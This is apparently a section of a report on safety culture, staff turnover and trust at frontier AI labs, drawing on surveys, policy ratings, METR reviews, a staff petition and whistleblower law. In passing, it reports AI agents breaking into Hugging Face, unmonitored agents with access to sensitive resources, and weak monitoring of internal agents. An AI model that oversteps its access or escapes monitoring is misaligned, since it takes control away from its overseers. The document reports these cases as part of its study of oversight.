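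Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Its sample suits this question better than SignalFire's because it leaves out sales and other non-technical staff. But it also leaves out managers, so it covers only one side of the researcher-manager relationship. It also does not separate safety staff from other researchers.

Zeki's growth figures may matter more for trust than its ratios. OpenAI's research and engineering headcount has grown by about 97 per cent a year, close to the doubling in the example, and Anthropic's by 152 per cent. At that rate, even if nobody left, only 40 per cent of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at the end of a year would have been there at the start. At DeepMind, which grew by 27 per cent a year, the figure would be 79 per cent. So Anthropic can retain staff better than its rivals and still have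 many who have never seen their leaders handle a warning.

Zeki found that 13 of the 29 people who wrote the 2021 paper on AlphaFold 2 had left DeepMind, which Nolan describes as heavy losses. The losses look less dramatic when spread over five years. They come to about 11 per cent a year, roughly the rate at which Anthropic lost its recruits in SignalFire's data.

DeepMind's staff have had other reasons to reconsider their trust. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had tightened its reviews of research papers, making it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in its products. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". In August 2026 Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind to become its chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took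 over.

### Safety staff who left OpenAI in 2024

Kokotajlo gave the best-known estimate of how many safety staff OpenAI lost. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained by August 2024. He thought the people who left had each given up without coordinating their departures.

At OpenAI's general departure rate of 18 per cent a year, this group would have lost about five people in a full year. By Kokotajlo's count, it lost 14 in eight months. Even if that count was off by several people, these researchers were leaving unusually fast. About 53 per cent of the group remained. If people left independently of one another, both members would still have been there in only about 28 per cent of the original pairs of colleagues.

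But Kokotajlo's count has weaknesses. He had left in April, so he relied partly on what others told him. He counted only people concerned with future AGI, not staff who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing models. Some of those who remained had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. He also could not speak for everyone's reasons for leaving. John Schulman left for Anthropic, a competitor.

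Earlier that year, Transformer had counted eight departures among people known for their concern about safety, including two dismissals. It also looked at the ten people, excluding administrative and communications staff, who had contributed to a post about a Superalignment grant scheme. Only three of them still worked at OpenAI five months later, and one of those three, Collin Burns, had left by August. Ten people are too few to represent OpenAI's safety staff, and two of them had led its non-profit and social impact work.

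Transformer's count offers some support for the idea that the most worried leave first. It named four people who apparently hadn't signed the 2023 staff letter, and all four had gone by May 2024, though OpenAI had dismissed one of them. But Transformer noticed these four because they had left. A fair test would follow everyone who didn't sign, about 5 per cent of the staff, and compare them with those who did.

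Lists of public resignations don't show whether the number is high or low, because they don't include how many people worked at or left the companies overall. El Observador calls Coxon's exit in September 2026 the twelfth at OpenAI or Anthropic since Anthropic was founded more than five years earlier. Its list counts all of Anthropic's founders as one exit and leaves out people who left without giving a safety reason. It includes Caitlin Kalinowski, who ran robotics at OpenAI and objected to the company's agreement with the Pentagon.

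### Changes of safety leader at OpenAI

Two of OpenAI's safety teams have changed leaders often. The Preparedness team assesses whether models could cause catastrophes, and the safety systems group does much of the company's other safety work.

| Post | Holder | Period | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of Preparedness | Aleksander Mądry | Until July 2024 | OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning |
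| Head of Preparedness | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to spring 2025 | He became an intern on a healthcare team at OpenAI |
| Head of Preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro | From February 2026 | He was still in the post in July 2026 |
| Head of safety systems | Lilian Weng | Until late 2024 | She left and joined another AI company |
| Head of safety systems | Johannes Heidecke | Late 2024 to July 2026 | He left during a reorganisation |
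| Head of safety systems | Saachi Jain | From July 2026 | She began as interim head |

Obsolete reports that OpenAI did not publicly announce Mądry's move or Quiñonero Candela's when they happened. A former senior employee told the publication that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any power.

After Quiñonero Candela's move, OpenAI spread preparedness work across several teams. It put decisions about safeguards under the Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee whose chair changes every year. OpenAI's spokesperson said this would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. A new chair may well question old assumptions, but staff have little time to learn how each chair reacts to bad news. The first chair, Sandhini Agarwal, left the company in July 2026.

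The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reports that Altman called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate" for head of preparedness. Six months later, it was unclear how much of a team there was to lead. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied this and told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Both sides agree that senior staff in different teams now hold these responsibilities, so the dispute is partly about what counts as a team.

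Outsiders can also learn little about turnover from a team's closure. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI moved all seven members to other teams when it disbanded the group early in 2026. No one left the company then, but the members no longer had Joshua Achiam as their shared leader. He resigned that July.

Executives outside safety were also leaving OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Altman's deputy, the former chief operating officer and the chief revenue officer among those who left within about a month. One source described the departures as a long-overdue clearing of underperforming leaders. Staff therefore cannot infer from Heidecke's exit alone that OpenAI cared less about safety than about other work.

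### The merger of safety into research

Heidecke's departure came with a larger change in July 2026, when OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its head of alignment, and made her vice-president of research and safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls it the second such change in less than two years.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, argued that the merger would give safety staff an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. This argument is good, though incomplete, and it fits Ren and colleagues' advice to involve testers early. A safety researcher who works alongside the developers can object to a design before anyone has spent months on it, and gets to know the people she may later have to warn.

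Critics reply that a safety team inside the research organisation has less independence and less power to delay or block a product than one that reports separately. When two separate teams disagree about a test result, someone above both of them has to settle the dispute. In a merged organisation, a single executive can settle it, and the people above may never hear about it. If that executive also has to deliver new models on time, the safety team reports to someone under production pressure.

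Both sides can find support in Chen's memo to staff. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had shortened greatly, so safety work was harder to coordinate than ever. Closer coordination would help with that problem but would not give testers more time, and Chen treats the faster schedule as a fact to which safety work must adapt.

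Gizmodo's generous reading is that a young industry may have to keep changing when it does safety work. Gizmodo also says there is no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to launch faster. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra two months after the merger is further evidence against the critics' worst fears, even if outside pressure made that decision easier.

The arguments for and against are compatible because they concern different stages of the work. Developers could include safety researchers from the beginning, and the company could let those researchers escalate a disputed launch beyond Glaese to someone not responsible for the schedule. Records of how often safety staff used that route, and what happened afterwards, would be better evidence than the organisation chart.

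### Should worried staff leave?

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks researchers who prioritise safety should leave frontier AI companies. In an open letter to researchers at the leading companies on 8 October 2026, he argued that the companies' safety efforts were not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because those efforts sometimes conflict with the goal of releasing the next model (Bengio, 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*).

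Bengio also distrusts the reasons people give themselves for staying. He wrote that he once played down the dangers because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He also quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who thought disaster quite possible but had resigned themselves to making their own part of the work as safe as they could. In 2024, Kokotajlo similarly warned Goldman that the majority view and people's incentives shape what seems reasonable inside a company, so its staff naturally conclude that the world is better off if their company wins.

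Bengio conceded that there are "real reasons to continue", above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He also has an interest in the outcome, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safe AI, and he writes in the letter that it lacks people like his readers. This doesn't make him wrong, and he is offering them another place to work.

The opposing argument is that when worried staff leave, the company loses the people most likely to object. The economist Albert Hirschman described this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work.

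In Hirschman's best-known example, the most demanding customers of Nigeria's state railway switched to lorries instead of complaining. Public money covered the railway's losses, so losing these customers did not force it to improve. A developer that can easily replace staff who leave is under similarly little pressure to improve. OpenAI hired 5.7 researchers and engineers for each one who left in 2025, so a few resignations would hardly slow it down unless those leaving had rare skills or went all at once.

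Voice can fail too. Hirschman discussed American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in government, believing they could do more good inside. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, whose objections everyone could predict and so discount. A safety researcher who objects to every launch could end up in the same position. Managers have more reason to listen to someone they might lose, but the threat of leaving works only if people sometimes carry it out.

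Whether one resignation weakens dissent depends on how many dissenters remain and how colleagues react. Suppose a company would delay a launch if at least three people on its review group objected, and four members are willing to. If one of the four leaves, the company still delays the launch, but if two leave, the launch goes ahead. If one resigns publicly and that persuades two silent members to speak, the group then has five objectors.

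There is some evidence that Coxon's resignation had the second effect. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that employees at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google discussed his posts in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. Six people said some workers were now urging top executives to pause development. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote, approvingly. The same week, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

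Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that, unlike earlier leavers, Coxon had the public support of important colleagues who stayed. His exit may have drawn this support because many colleagues already agreed with him, and it might have achieved much less in a company whose other critics had already left. The Irish Times based its account on about a dozen employees, and people who talk to reporters are probably more willing than most to speak up.

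Hirschman later accepted that exit and voice can strengthen each other. In a 1993 essay on the collapse of East Germany, he described how seeing thousands of people leave in 1989 encouraged others to stay and protest. But a researcher who takes a better-paid job and says nothing gives her colleagues no such encouragement, and her company also loses her objections.

Some people try to combine an outsider's independence with an insider's access. Joe Benton's move to METR, which he discusses in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), is an example. An evaluator can criticise a company without depending on it for a salary, and may see some of the same records as its staff. But Benton can no longer object in the meeting where a launch is decided, and what he sees depends on the company continuing to give him access.

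## What outside reviews, ratings and staff petitions show

Evaluators such as METR see more of an AI developer than other outsiders do. Everyone else has to judge its culture from its published policies, reviewers' reports and statements signed by its staff. These sources seldom show directly whether staff trust their leaders, because they were written for other purposes.

### Ratings of written policies

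SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored the safety policies of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It used 65 criteria, each marked from 0 to 100 per cent. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent overall and OpenAI second with 33. The median was 18. A company that copied the best practices found among the 12 would score 54.

The three criteria on culture cover whether leaders commit to managing risk, whether attention to risk is part of daily work, and whether staff can speak up. Anthropic scored 90 per cent on speaking up. It promised in its policy that staff could report breaches anonymously to the executive overseeing the policy, that the company would protect them from retaliation, and that complaints about that executive could go to the board. It also ruled out exit agreements that would discourage former staff from raising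 safety concerns in public. OpenAI scored 25 per cent because its policy mentioned whistleblowing but did not promise protection from retaliation.

At most seven of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or less on speaking up, not eight as SaferAI states. SaferAI gives higher scores to five: Anthropic, the Emirati company G42, Microsoft, xAI and OpenAI.

A company can earn marks for doing very little. xAI got 50 per cent for its leaders' commitment partly by writing that it "seriously considers safety and security". Anthropic got 50 per cent for everyday risk culture because it promised regular training in information security, which has little to do with whether a researcher can question a launch. xAI also got 75 per cent for speaking up, based on a policy it published six months after Benjamin De Kraker said it had told him to delete a post or lose his job. His post was about a model's coding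 ability, not a danger, so xAI did not necessarily contradict itself. But an employee who remembered the episode would probably give it more weight than the policy.

SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that they grade documents, not conduct, so a company's rating may be too high or too low depending on how much it writes. They note, for example, that xAI had promised to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without a report on them. They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 to write its policy. G42 came third overall and tied with Anthropic on speaking up, which is less impressive if the people who graded the policy had also helped to write it.

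The ranking also depends on what the raters count. SaferAI gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5 per cent and DeepMind 20 because it looked beyond the written policies. Scores go out of date, too. Anthropic's score was for the May 2025 version of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

A low score is still useful to staff because it can show that a company has not promised in writing to protect people who report problems. Without that promise, an employee has nothing to cite if a manager punishes her for reporting one, though even a high score means only that she would have a promise to cite.

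The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, publishes the AI Safety Index, which covers more than written policies and uses 33 indicators in six areas. Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025) reports that Anthropic got the highest grade in the July 2025 edition, a C+, and that the institute thought no company had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan" for controlling increasingly powerful systems. That edition also credited OpenAI as the only one of seven companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI did badly on whistleblowing in SaferAI's rating because SaferAI looked for a promise in a different document rather than a published policy.

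A single grade hides such differences. A company could raise its grade by publishing more safety research while its testers became more afraid of the head of research.

### What METR concluded about Anthropic and OpenAI

Reviewers with inside access can compare what a company writes with what it does, if the company lets them publish what they find. When SaferAI rated 12 companies, none promised in its policy not to interfere with outside reviewers' reports.

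METR began a pilot review of four developers in February 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the claim in its February risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

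Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's next report, from August, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of its safeguards or training. After reading examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

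Their explanation for the low risk limits what anyone can infer from it about Anthropic's culture. If a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, even a careless company will avoid one. Treating the low risk as evidence of a good culture would be similar to the mistake NASA's managers made when they took each shuttle's safe return as evidence that they had been right to fly.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold Anthropic had set itself. Thresholds are supposed to spare staff from having to argue each case, as Kroll and colleagues recommend. They work less well if the company alone decides whether it has crossed one, because a worried employee then has to convince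 the company that it has.

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks in July and August 2026. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several weaknesses in how the company monitored its own AI agents. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, though the researchers had not checked the fixes. Employees had reportedly warned executives months earlier that monitoring of the newest models was inadequate. If so, OpenAI's leaders did not need the review to alert them to the general problem, though it may have found weaknesses that the employees had missed.

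The companies gave METR different amounts of access and freedom to publish:

| Review | What reviewers could see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring, July to August 2026 | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Reviewers could publish only a summary. OpenAI could redact it, and they could not disclose redactions on their own |
| Anthropic's risk report on misalignment, October 2026 | The internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
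| Anthropic's risk report on automated research, November 2026 | The private report and extensive other data | Anthropic could redact, but METR could say so and say whether its findings depended on what was missing |

Readers of a redacted review have to trust the reviewers as well as the company. METR found that AI was considerably speeding up Anthropic's own research. However, thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that the public version of its review omits some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. Anthropic may have had good commercial reasons for the omissions. By disclosing them, METR at least lets readers know how much they are taking on trust.

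### Why reviewers need staff who will talk

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun receiving the inside access that Amodei had promised evaluators in September. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what the METR staff publish about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public.

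Even with this access, reviewers need employees to tell them which records matter and what the records leave out. For example, a document may show that executives approved a launch, but not that a tester had earlier withheld a doubtful result. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

Suppose three of a department's 60 employees know of a serious problem, and a reviewer interviews ten people chosen at random. The chance that she meets at least one of the three is about 43 per cent. If each of them would mention the problem only half the time, her chance of hearing about it falls to about 23 per cent. If managers choose whom she interviews, they can reduce that chance to zero.

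Private interviews would help because, in a small team, it is hard to keep a manager from learning what an employee said in front of a colleague. Staff also need to know that they are allowed to talk. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on the risk of misaligned AI. OpenAI has sent its staff a more confusing message, because it dismissed its main technical contact for METR and, by his account, said that he had communicated with METR in the wrong way.

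Reviewers depend on the company's candour in other ways too. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists some of what Anthropic described in its August report, including an occasion when unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. A company that left such an episode out of its own report could look safer than Anthropic to anyone who read only the reports.

Anthropic compares METR's team to the inspectors regulators place permanently inside large banks. Unlike a bank, which cannot choose its inspectors or send them away, Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Anthropic says its evaluators should be independent and hold no shares in the company. They would still have reason to avoid annoying a company that could end their access, although METR has repeatedly published criticism of Anthropic and then received more access.

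### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

Staff can also speak to outsiders directly. Many did so by signing "Pacing the Frontier", which was published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They warned that AI systems that do AI research might improve faster than people could understand or control them.

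According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, 1,134 people signed on the first day. Willison later gave the total as 1,324. Andrew Trask compared the signatures from each company with the number of people who listed it as their employer on LinkedIn, and thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces the results:

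| Company | Share who signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

Many of the companies' leaders signed too, so these percentages are not a reliable measure of how worried each company's staff were or how little they trusted their leaders. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the statement. Axios also quotes Sam Altman saying on a podcast after the breach that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

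At Anthropic, therefore, an employee who signed was publicly agreeing with the chief executive. The high share of signatories there could mean that staff were especially worried, trusted Amodei's judgement, or thought signing was good for their careers. The "Right to Warn" letter of 2024 had only 11 signatories from OpenAI, but they were criticising how AI companies, including their own, treated staff, so each of their signatures is better evidence of willingness to disagree with leaders.

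The request was also easy to support because it did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause. An employee could sign and still be afraid to call for delaying an imminent launch.

People with very different opinions of their employers signed, and a count of signatures does not distinguish between them. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has a copy of the list from the first day, which includes both Amodei and Jacob Coxon. Coxon resigned from Anthropic six weeks later and said that the company was not acting responsibly. Josh Engels signed as a Google employee shortly before he left for METR.

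The percentages are rough. LinkedIn profiles can be out of date, and some employees do not have one. Trask counted signatures by searching the petition's website for each company's name, which could count a person twice if the name appeared in both their job title and their employer's name. Double counting probably made little difference, since the saved list has 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google, only slightly fewer than Trask found.

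The figure for Google DeepMind has a larger problem. The list gives most of these signatories' employer simply as Google, and at least one worked for Google Cloud, but Trask's count of 10,219 employees appears to cover DeepMind alone. The 199 signatures would be about 0.1 per cent of Alphabet's staff. The true figure for DeepMind is below 1.9 per cent, unless LinkedIn greatly overstates DeepMind's size.

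The saved list also has 267 anonymous entries, almost a quarter of the total. It is odd that so many people hid their names when even chief scientists had signed. Some may have feared their managers, but others may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers online or trouble with a visa. Each anonymous entry includes the person's employer, so researchers could compare the share of anonymous signers at each company. A much higher share at one company would be a reason to ask its staff why, and could be better evidence of fear than the total number of signatures.

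Hardly anyone from xAI seems to have signed the statement, and thezvi calls the company the only one conspicuously missing. Its staff may disagree with the statement, fear Elon Musk's reaction or not know the organisers.

### What the law requires for people who report danger

A petition does not help an employee who has found a specific problem and needs somewhere to report it. In June 2025, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues recommended in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that the state protect whistleblowers and give outside evaluators legal protection, under the principle of "trust but verify". California passed SB 53 that September, though critics say late amendments narrowed the law's protections.

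SB 53 forbids AI developers from punishing certain employees who report concerns to California's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to a manager or colleague with the authority to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities create a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that the company has violated SB 53. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share the reports and their responses with officers and directors every quarter.

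The law covers employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities should qualify, but Coxon, who worked on pretraining, might not have. The tester may still wonder whether a few noisy test runs give her reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic danger. The law protects her least while she is unsure, even though a warning at that stage would give her company the most time to check.

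California can also fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own published safety policy. This gives staff another authority to complain to if leaders ignore the policy. But the fines may encourage companies to write vaguer policies, because a statement that a company "may consider" something is hard to violate. SaferAI's ratings give companies the opposite incentive, since vague promises score lower.

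The EU's AI Act extends existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, gives examples of a healthy risk culture. These include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and internal channels that people use and managers respond to. These are only examples, so a company can sign the code without running such a survey.

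Little is publicly known about whether staff at AI developers trust their reporting channels. A channel may receive no reports because the company has no problems or because staff are afraid to use it. Boeing had reporting systems, but many of its employees did not trust them.

### What outsiders could ask for

Reviewers, regulators and investors could ask AI developers for better evidence than this. Some of it would have to come from personnel records, which a review of a company's models would not normally include. They would also need to watch for managers who press staff to give favourable answers once a survey affects the company's reputation. The most useful requests would be:

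- **Anonymous surveys of safety climate, repeated every six months.** An outside organisation should run them and report results for safety staff separately, along with the response rate. The questions should cover what managers did when safety conflicted with a deadline, and how dangerous each person thinks the models are.
- **A record of safety warnings and what followed.** A rise from 12 warnings a year to 30 could mean that models had become more dangerous or that staff had become more willing to speak, so the record should also show how serious each warning was, how long leaders took to answer and whether anything changed. SB 53's quarterly reports to directors would be a starting point.
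- **The planned and actual testing time for each launch**, with a list of the tests that staff shortened or left out.
- **What happened to people who gave warnings.** Their promotions, pay and departures could be compared with those of similar colleagues who gave none.
- **How reviewers got their interviews**, including how many private ones they asked for, how many took place and who chose the employees.
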